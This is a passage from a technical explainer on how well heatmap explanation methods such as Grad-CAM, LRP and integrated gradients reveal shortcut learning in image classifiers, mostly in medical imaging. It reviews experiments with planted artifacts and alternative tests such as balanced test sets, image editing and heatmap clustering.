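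The experimenters also tried labels that were only partly random. If 80% of the images keep their correct label, the birds alone allow an accuracy of at most 80%, while the artifact still allows 100%. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages the accuracy the artifact adds on its own (from 50% to 100%) and the accuracy it adds to the rest of the image (from at most 80% to 100%). The average is at least 35 points out of a total gain of 50, so the artifact should get at least 70% of the credit. In general, if a share $r$ of the labels stays correct and the network is perfect, the artifact's share of the credit should be at least $1.5 - r$. Many of the heatmaps gave it less. For artifacts other than the watermark, even SHAP's maps did not show the artifact's share declining as expected when $r$ increased, although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

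A network that relies on a background shortcut can also produce maps with concentrated heat. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes the class activation maps of two networks as strongly concentrated, although boxes drawn from those maps scored only 0.50 and 0.24 on a standard measure of how well they match the true boxes. When only the object was visible, both networks performed at or barely above chance. Swapping the background changed about 74% of their predictions.

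### A tag on hand X-rays

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not know which shortcut to look for. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM.

The experimenters planted three artifacts (a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, the artifact always appeared with the class "pre-puberty".

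To confirm that a network relied on an artifact, the experimenters defined a spurious score. They took images that lacked the artifact and that the network assigned to other classes, added the artifact, and measured the share that moved into the artifact's class. If adding the tag moves 870 of 1,000 such images into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.87. They counted networks that scored above 0.85 as faulty, and networks that scored below 0.1 for every artifact and class as sound. This leaves out networks in between, such as one that uses a tag only in doubtful cases.

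Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag in the hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Better if | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
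|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty network on tagged images, and the ideal map | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern: faulty and sound networks on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: faulty and sound networks on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, variant: sound network on tagged images, and the ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

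The first row shows that the methods highlight the tag when it is visible and the network relies on it. The last row is the most worrying, because the maps of networks that did not use the tag were still moderately similar to a map of the tag alone. For plain gradients, the similarity was 0.65 with a faulty network and 0.56 with a sound one. In the dog photographs, the order reversed, with 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. Heat on the tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it.

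The second row is meant to simulate a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user to the fault. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed, which fits that conclusion. The other three methods scored below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps of faulty and sound networks did look different. The tag may not have caused that difference, because two sound networks trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps. A difference is also of little use to someone who sees only one network.

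With the blurred background, all four methods struggled even when the experimenters knew what to look for.

### Would people reject the faulty network?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants knew that the classifier might have learned a shortcut.

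Participants saw one of three types of explanation or only the network's predictions. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study used a ranking of the most influential training images and a concept-based method called TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "stripes". The median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation | Sound network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
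|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. They also had the most direct help, because TCAV can show the suspected concept by name with a score. A heatmap user still has to notice the artifact and decide whether the heat on it matters.

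The heatmaps helped somewhat. Without a warning, people who saw them gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale, against 4 for people who saw only predictions. They were less confident in the network, but not enough to reject it, and a warning did not lower the median further. Medians on such a short scale are crude, and with 200 people spread over 16 conditions, the results may be noisy. One sign of noise is that people who were warned but saw only predictions rated the faulty network above the sound one.

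Grad-CAM users had similar trouble in Achtibat and colleagues' study of black image borders, where they often concluded that the network used the border when it did not.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity measures were hard to interpret. They tested the measures on artificial heatmaps made of pure noise, for a simple task with hearts and ovals. The noise scored 0.97 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.00 for a perfect heatmap. On the other two measures, noise and perfect heatmaps both scored about 0.99.

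Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities close to zero for random images, so the measure evidently depends a lot on how researchers make and scale the images. This makes the absolute figures in the table of hand X-rays, and the rule of thumb for reading them, less reliable. Comparing a faulty network with a sound one, using the same method and dataset, is probably safer.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human viewer with a second classifier, which takes a heatmap as input and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a sound network. For each artifact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They then trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 30. The score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the heatmaps contain no usable information.

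Integrated gradients was the only heatmap method they tested on real networks. On a dataset of flat shapes, the scores were 0.80 for a planted square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise over the whole image. On a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, all three scores were between 0.98 and 1.00. The classifier did almost as well on images that had no artifact and belonged to an unrelated class, although their heatmaps showed no sign of trouble that a person could recognise.

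The reply shows that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut even when people don't see it, but it does less to solve the practical problem. The classifier did not need a description of the artifact, but it needed examples from 140 networks that the experimenters had already sorted into faulty and sound. Someone with one suspicious network and an unknown shortcut has no such examples. The classifier may also have detected side effects of training on altered images rather than the network's reliance on the artifact.

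### Watermarks that attract heat regardless

The most serious evidence of false alarms comes from *Feature salience* by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), who trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each. They placed a translucent watermark in the upper part of some images. In the first version of the dataset, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each. The third had no watermarks.

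The networks' AUC, averaged over 25 training runs, shows that the first version created a real shortcut:

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps for every test image with and without the watermark. They used five methods, none from the CAM family: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. For each map, they divided the average heat in the watermark's area by the average heat in the whole image.

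This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was visible and about 1 when it was not, regardless of the network's training dataset. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training or had appeared equally often on cats and dogs explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained on images without watermarks.

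A simple edge detector, which uses no neural network, also gave the watermark extra weight. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much a structure stands out in the image. To test which visual properties mattered, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The networks performed about as well as before, but with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the bright watermark now received less heat than the same area without it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained on images with watermarks. These methods therefore seem to respond strongly to the numbers that encode brightness.

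A second experiment used photographs of animals and vehicles, with the brightness of the whole image as the shortcut. Breaking the link between brightness and class lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.64. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to brightness in brighter images and less in darker ones, whether or not brightness had helped to predict the class.

Some of the heat on the watermark may have been faithful. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on marked images (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark affected some of their predictions, and a faithful map should show that. The watermark was still not a shortcut in those networks, because they had never learned to associate it with a class. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attributions, which might have helped to distinguish a watermark that counted towards "dog" from one that only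 disturbed the network. They tested only one type of architecture, with default settings for the heatmap methods.

In the best-known success of heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on an image classifier in 2019 and found heat on a photographer's copyright notice that appeared in many of the horse pictures. The usual account is that the heatmap revealed what the classifier had learned. But Clark and colleagues used LRP with the same settings and found similar heat on the watermark in their experiment whether or not it predicted the class. The heat on the copyright notice was therefore weak evidence of a shortcut on its own.

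The finding itself still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used the heatmap to decide what to test and then confirmed the shortcut by editing the pictures. When they removed the notice, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the notice onto a picture of a car, it predicted "horse".

### From other methods to the CAM family

The results on brightness may not apply to class activation maps. Integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and many forms of LRP in effect multiply a measure of sensitivity by the pixel's value or its difference from a reference, so changing how the image encodes brightness directly changes the heatmap. CAM and Grad-CAM multiply weights by the values of the last feature maps, which depend on the pixels only through the network's learned layers.

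Methods in the CAM family can also produce false alarms, but the causes are different. In a network with global average pooling and one output layer, heat on a watermark means that the cells there added to the class score, not that the network has learned a shortcut. A filter for sharp edges might respond to the lettering and add 2 to the score for "dog", even if the network has never seen a watermark. The map would be faithful even though the network had learned no shortcut. In networks with other final layers, Grad-CAM can also put heat on regions that have no influence on the score, as the blind-zone experiment showed.

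The textbook has the most direct check of false alarms for Grad-CAM. For the network trained without white squares, the heatmap never peaked on the square. But plain saliency also scored 0% in that test, and plain gradients were among the methods that produced false alarms in the hand X-rays. The results may differ because the tests measured false alarms differently, since a heatmap can show a lot of heat on a marker without peaking there. The 0% is therefore not good evidence that Grad-CAM is less prone to false alarms than the methods Adebayo and Clark tested.

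The finding that diffuse artifacts are hard to detect applies more readily to class activation maps. Zhou and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and other methods on blur, noise and colour changes, and no method was reliable across all of them. Google PAIR describes a network that classified animals by their colour, although its gradient maps highlighted the face and body, as a viewer would hope. Class activation maps can likewise highlight the expected region without showing that the network relied on its colour.

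Researchers can test in advance whether Grad-CAM would reveal a particular artifact in a particular type of image. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run," in which researchers train a network that is certain to use a known artifact and check whether the planned heatmap method highlights it. A hospital that worries about metal tags could assign random labels to its own X-rays, plant tags so that only they predict the label, and compute the maps with the software it intends to use. If the maps miss the tags in this test, their failure to highlight tags in the real network is no reason to believe that network ignores them.

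## Which other tests find shortcuts that heatmaps miss?

Researchers can look for shortcuts that heatmaps miss by changing the image or the test data and measuring the effect on the predictions. They can also compare many heatmaps at once, or search the network's activations for information it should not need. Tests that depend less on suspecting a particular shortcut in advance tend to give weaker evidence about what the network uses.

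### Covering the object

A researcher can test for shortcuts by covering the object, which requires knowing where the valid evidence is but not what the shortcut might be. If a network still separates sick from healthy patients when the lungs are hidden, it can use something else in the image.

Sourget and colleagues applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and to the eye photographs described earlier. Besides the full images, they made versions with the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or inside a box, and versions with everything else blacked out. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each of the five versions and tested them on all five.

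Networks trained with a black box over the lungs reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the rest of the picture contained useful information beyond those three facts. These figures show what a network can learn from covered images, but networks trained on full images are better evidence about an ordinary classifier. For all five findings in the study, the networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone, where their AUC was near or below 0.5 for some findings.

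Some evidence outside the lung outline is legitimate, since the heart lies there and fluid collects at the edge of the lungs. Pneumonia affects the lung tissue, so a shortcut is a more likely explanation when a model detects it from outside the outline.

However, the network was trained on whole X-rays, which contain no black, lung-shaped holes. Its filters respond to the edge of the hole, and their wide receptive fields spread that response into uncovered cells. The AUC can therefore fall even if the network did not depend on the hidden pixels. The poor results on lungs alone may mean that the lungs supplied little of the evidence, or only that the black surroundings disrupted the network. The same doubt applies to the blanked rectangles in the race study.

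The hole can also reveal information. A mask cut along the lungs still shows their size and part of the outline of the heart between them. A box hides the outline, but its dimensions still vary from patient to patient. Retraining on covered images makes them familiar to the network, but the test then evaluates a new network. A useful control is to cover an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. If the score drops just as much, the hole itself is probably the cause.

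### Adding or removing an artifact

A researcher who suspects a particular artifact can make a much smaller change by erasing it from some images and pasting it into others. The spurious score in the planted-shortcut experiments works this way. Because the rest of the image stays the same, the change in the prediction measures the effect of the artifact.

Suspected shortcuts are worth testing both by removing them from images and by adding them. Suppose a network labels a patient sick if it detects either a lesion or a metal tag. Erasing the tag from the X-ray of a patient with a lesion leaves the label unchanged, which could suggest that the network doesn't use the tag. Pasting the tag onto a healthy patient's X-ray changes the label and exposes the shortcut.

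The test works best for objects with clear boundaries. An image editor can't cut out a scanner's noise pattern, and a crudely pasted tag may have sharp edges that a real one lacks. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Ensuring medical AI safety* that an artifact may overlap the relevant tissue, so removing it destroys valid evidence too.

### Edits by an image generator

Image generators can make changes that would be hard to paste in by hand, such as an enlarged heart. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, first released in 2025, that adds a finding requested in a short text prompt to a real chest X-ray. The tool combines an existing chest X-ray generator with a general method for modifying images, without further training.

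A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited images, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal X-rays. They judged 745 (93%) realistic. For six of the findings, the requested change was present in 89% to 99% of cases. The tool was less reliable for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so Cooke and colleagues left these out of the later experiments.

They then tested four existing networks on normal X-rays and on six edited versions of each, with one finding added per version. They measured how many percentile points each prediction moved. If a patient's pneumonia score rises from the 30th to the 90th percentile, for example, the change is 60 points.

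In every network, adding a single finding changed the predictions for the others. In one large pre-trained network, ElixrB, the predictions for pneumonia and edema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 points. Another, Ark+, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 points. The networks seem to have learned that a patient with one disease is likely to have others. This shortcut would be easy to miss on a heatmap, because the heatmap would highlight real signs of a different disease.

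However, the edits sometimes added findings that the prompt had not requested. When the prompt requested edema, 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart, as did 35% to 50% for most other findings. A higher score for an enlarged heart was therefore often correct. Changes in the hernia score are better evidence, because readers did not often see hernias that the prompt had not requested.

The tool may also leave traces that people cannot see. Cooke and colleagues found changes in brightness only where they expected them, but they acknowledge that subtle changes could still affect the test. Running normal X-rays through the tool with a prompt that adds nothing would help measure this effect.

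Retraining gives some further support. When tested on PadChest, a collection it had not trained on, a network trained on both real and edited images did better on five of six findings than a similar network trained only on real images. The AUC for hernia rose from 0.78 to 0.90. Some of the gain may come from more varied training images. Because each edited image contained only one added finding, the network also developed a new tendency to underestimate other findings when one was present.

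### Testing on different patients

Testing a network on data from another hospital requires no artificial images. It can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, as it did for the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues. But a drop in accuracy is not enough to identify the cause, since the patients, the machines and the way doctors assign labels may all differ between hospitals.

A network that does well at the second hospital may still rely on a shortcut. Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so drains and the diagnosis occur together at almost every hospital. A network that detects the drain could pass the test at many hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

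If researchers suspect that a network uses some factor as a shortcut, and they have labels for that factor, they can assemble a test set in which it no longer predicts the diagnosis. In the invented hospital example, the tag rule was right 90% of the time. If half of the sick and half of the healthy patients have tags, the rule is right 50% of the time, and always wrong for sick patients without a tag. Average accuracy can hide such a failure if the network uses the tag only in doubtful cases. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of diagnosis and factor where the network does worst.

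Achara and colleagues used this measure to study shortcuts related to sex. They trained networks on 10,000 chest X-rays, of which only 50 broke the link between sex and fluid around the lungs. On a balanced test set, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 66%, but only 26% in the worst group. In a similar experiment with hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs, the figures were 68% and 21%. Such low accuracy in one group almost certainly means that the network has learned to rely on the link.

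This is strong evidence, and it requires no heatmap. The main difficulty is finding enough patients in the rare groups. Even with celebrity photographs, Achara and colleagues had only 1,374 blond men for training. Balancing one factor can also leave another unbalanced. For example, a test set balanced by sex may still have most of its sick patients from one hospital.

### Grouping thousands of heatmaps

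In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020, first released in 2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues automated the search for unusual groups of heatmaps, using LRP, a method outside the CAM family.

One method computes a heatmap for every image of a class and links each map to the ones it most resembles. It then divides the maps into clusters and calculates how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within them. It repeats this for different numbers of clusters and averages the results into a separability score. A high score suggests that the network recognises some images of the class differently from the rest. A person then checks whether the images in the most distinct clusters share an artifact.

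In ImageNet, this revealed a group of garbage trucks with the same watermark, a group of scarves (labelled "stole") on mannequins, and a group of laptops that all showed the same computer-generated lid. The score is only a guide, though. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good examples, and the suspicious cluster, whose heatmaps highlighted men's upper bodies, ranked third.

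The method can also miss shortcuts. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each with 20% of the images of one digit coloured. The score was clearly raised for six of the digits. For the digit 8, it stayed near zero even though the network often misread other coloured digits as 8s. Grouping class activation maps would be less likely to reveal a shortcut based on colour, because they have a single value per cell, while the LRP maps in this test had separate values for red, green and blue.

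To test what the clusters suggested, Anders and colleagues added the artifacts to all the validation images. A pattern of puzzle pieces from the class "jigsaw puzzle" made accuracy collapse. The watermark from the garbage trucks hardly affected it, although it had stood out strongly in the heatmaps. Anyone who relied on the heatmaps alone would have ranked the watermark as a serious problem. Accuracy is a fairly blunt measure, though, so the watermark may still have shifted some scores.

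They also tried to remove the artifacts' influence. One approach adds the artifact to images of every class and continues the training, so that it no longer predicts any one of them. For the puzzle pattern, this brought accuracy on the altered images back to about 50%. The other approach needs no retraining. It estimates a direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) along which a layer's values differ between images with and without the artifact, and changes the values $a$ to

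$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

Here $z$ is the average for images without the artifact. The formula sets the artifact's strength to that average and leaves all other directions unchanged. It works only if $v$ represents the artifact and nothing useful. Many of the method's ImageNet tests simulated the artifact by adding $v$ itself, which makes success easier than with real artifacts.

Pahde and colleagues use such directions to find affected images. They start with a few known examples, calculate the direction, and rank the other images by how strongly their values point along it. A person checks the top of the list, corrects the labels, and repeats the process. The artifact does not need to have a location, so the ranking can in principle find a colour shift as well as a plaster on the skin.

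### OSCAR: comparing region rankings across networks

OSCAR (December 2025), the method of Achara and colleagues introduced earlier, starts from the median ranks of the image regions for three networks: the one under test, the balanced one and the one that predicts sex. The regions can come from a grid, the edges in the images or an anatomical atlas, and the method also works with heatmaps other than Grad-CAM.

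OSCAR then fits a straight line that predicts the tested network's ranks from the balanced network's ranks and keeps the differences between actual and predicted ranks. It does the same for the network that predicts sex and correlates the two sets of differences.

Suppose the balanced network's ranks lead us to expect a region to be 40th for the tested network and 50th for the sex network, but it is actually 10th and 15th. The differences are −30 and −35. Both networks find the region more important than expected, so it raises the correlation. With the differences for each of $n$ regions rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is

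$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} z_r^{\text{tested}}\, z_r^{\text{sex}}$$

Each product in the sum is one region's contribution, and a map of these products shows where the two networks agree.

Beyond X-rays, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for celebrity photographs and 0.89 for brain scans of patients with and without Alzheimer's disease. Achara and colleagues found that the correlations changed little when they retrained the networks from different random starting points. When they weakened the link between hair colour and gender in the training data, the correlation for photographs fell and eventually became negative, whereas for X-rays it mostly just approached zero. They suggest that this difference reflects a localised cue in faces and a diffuse one in X-rays. That fits what we know of the two tasks, but two datasets are limited evidence.

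OSCAR tests whether a correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and recalculating the correlation each time. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because shuffling treats neighbouring regions as independent. For ResNet-50 they are far from independent, since Grad-CAM stretches 49 values over the image and a grid of 16 × 16-pixel blocks then divides it into 196 regions.

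Achara and colleagues ran a more convincing test by changing the network's behaviour. They reweighted the last feature maps, cell by cell, to favour regions linked to the diagnosis over regions linked to sex or gender. As a control, they moved the weights to the wrong places. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Network and images | Original | Reweighted | Weights in wrong places |
|---|---|---|---|
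| ResNet-50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The large improvement for ResNet-50 on faces is good evidence that the map had found regions that mattered. The X-ray results are much weaker, as one might expect if the cue is spread over the whole image. The researchers used labelled images from the balanced test set to choose the strength of the weights, and strong weights could reverse a region's contribution instead of only reducing it.

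A researcher who has the labels for OSCAR can usually also run the balanced test, which is simpler and measures the harm directly. Unlike the balanced test, OSCAR indicates where the cue lies.

### Searching without a suspect

Researchers can use an autoencoder to look for shortcuts without first guessing what they are. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Müller and colleagues used a type trained so that each number tends to represent a separate property, such as brightness or size. They compressed images into 10 or 32 numbers and looked for those that differed most between the classes. To find out what a number represents, a person varies it while keeping the others fixed and watches how the reconstructed image changes.

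Changing one number made the lemon in the photographs grow or shrink, which revealed the zoom shortcut. In a set of COVID-19 X-rays, another number controlled the patient's position, and patients with the disease appeared closer to the scanner. In all six datasets tested, including one of audio recordings, at least one of the three most predictive numbers corresponded to a shortcut.

The method is well suited to properties such as size and position, which a heatmap does not identify. However, it examines the dataset rather than the classifier, so it shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones a network has learned. One number may also combine a shortcut with a valid sign, as in the COVID-19 images, where the appearance of the lungs changed along with the patient's position. The autoencoder may lose small details when it compresses an image, so the method could miss a tiny tag.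 Five of the six datasets had shortcuts that were already known, and the study does not show how often the method would falsely report a shortcut in clean data.

Other methods examine the network's representation of the image, or embedding. In ResNet-50, this is usually the list of 2,048 averages that precedes the output layer. *ShortKit-ML*, a software package by Cajas and colleagues, includes more than 20 ways to check whether embeddings contain information about a factor such as sex, beyond what the diagnosis explains.

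The researchers tested 12 of these methods on artificial embeddings with a known signal. Three raised an alarm every time, even when there was no signal, and four never did. Requiring at least seven alarms removed the false positives, but it meant that four of the remaining five methods had to agree. This rule missed the weakest signals, for which only five methods raised an alarm.

On embeddings of real chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, six to eight of 13 methods detected sex. Three of the 13 always raise an alarm. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex on CheXpert, and two or three did on another collection, MIMIC-CXR. But the number of alarms is a poor measure of how much information about sex an embedding contains. For one network on MIMIC-CXR, a simple classifier could identify sex almost perfectly from the embedding, yet only six of the 13 methods raised an alarm.

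Clearly detecting information in a network's features does not show that the network uses it, as Cajas and colleagues acknowledge. In the OSCAR experiments, for example, Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict sex from the features of their X-ray networks. It did about equally well on the network trained on heavily skewed data (AUC 0.92) and the one trained on balanced data (0.91), yet the balanced network performed much better on its worst group.

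*There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) identifies the layers in which a shortcut appears by looking at how early in a network the prediction becomes fixed. The depth of these layers was related to how visually complex the shortcut was and how much the network relied on it. Researchers can use this to choose which part of a network to examine, but they would still have to find out what the cue is.

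### From a suspicion to a test

Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues. They considered 173 papers published since 2010 and analysed 37 in detail. The detection methods they found examined the model, the data, or the uncertainty and bias of the predictions.

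Heatmaps are cheap enough to be a sensible place to start, as long as a stronger test follows. For a skin-cancer classifier, the work might go in this order:

1. List the recorded factors, such as clinic, camera, sex and age, and check which ones predict the diagnosis in the training data. Run a balanced test for each of these, whatever the heatmaps show.
2. Compute heatmaps for a large random sample that includes errors and doubtful cases, and group them. Suppose one group has heat on a ruler beside the mole.
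3. Write down what should happen if the network uses the ruler. Erasing it should lower the score for "malignant", and adding it to photographs of harmless moles should raise that score.
4. Make both changes, and alter a similar area of plain skin as a control. If only the ruler changes the score, the network uses it. If neither change has an effect, the heat on the ruler was probably misleading.
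5. If the shortcut is real, retrain the network and repeat the whole search, because it may have switched to another cue, as the networks in the knee X-ray experiment did.
6. Test the final network on patients from a clinic that supplied none of the training images, even if the heatmaps looked normal throughout.
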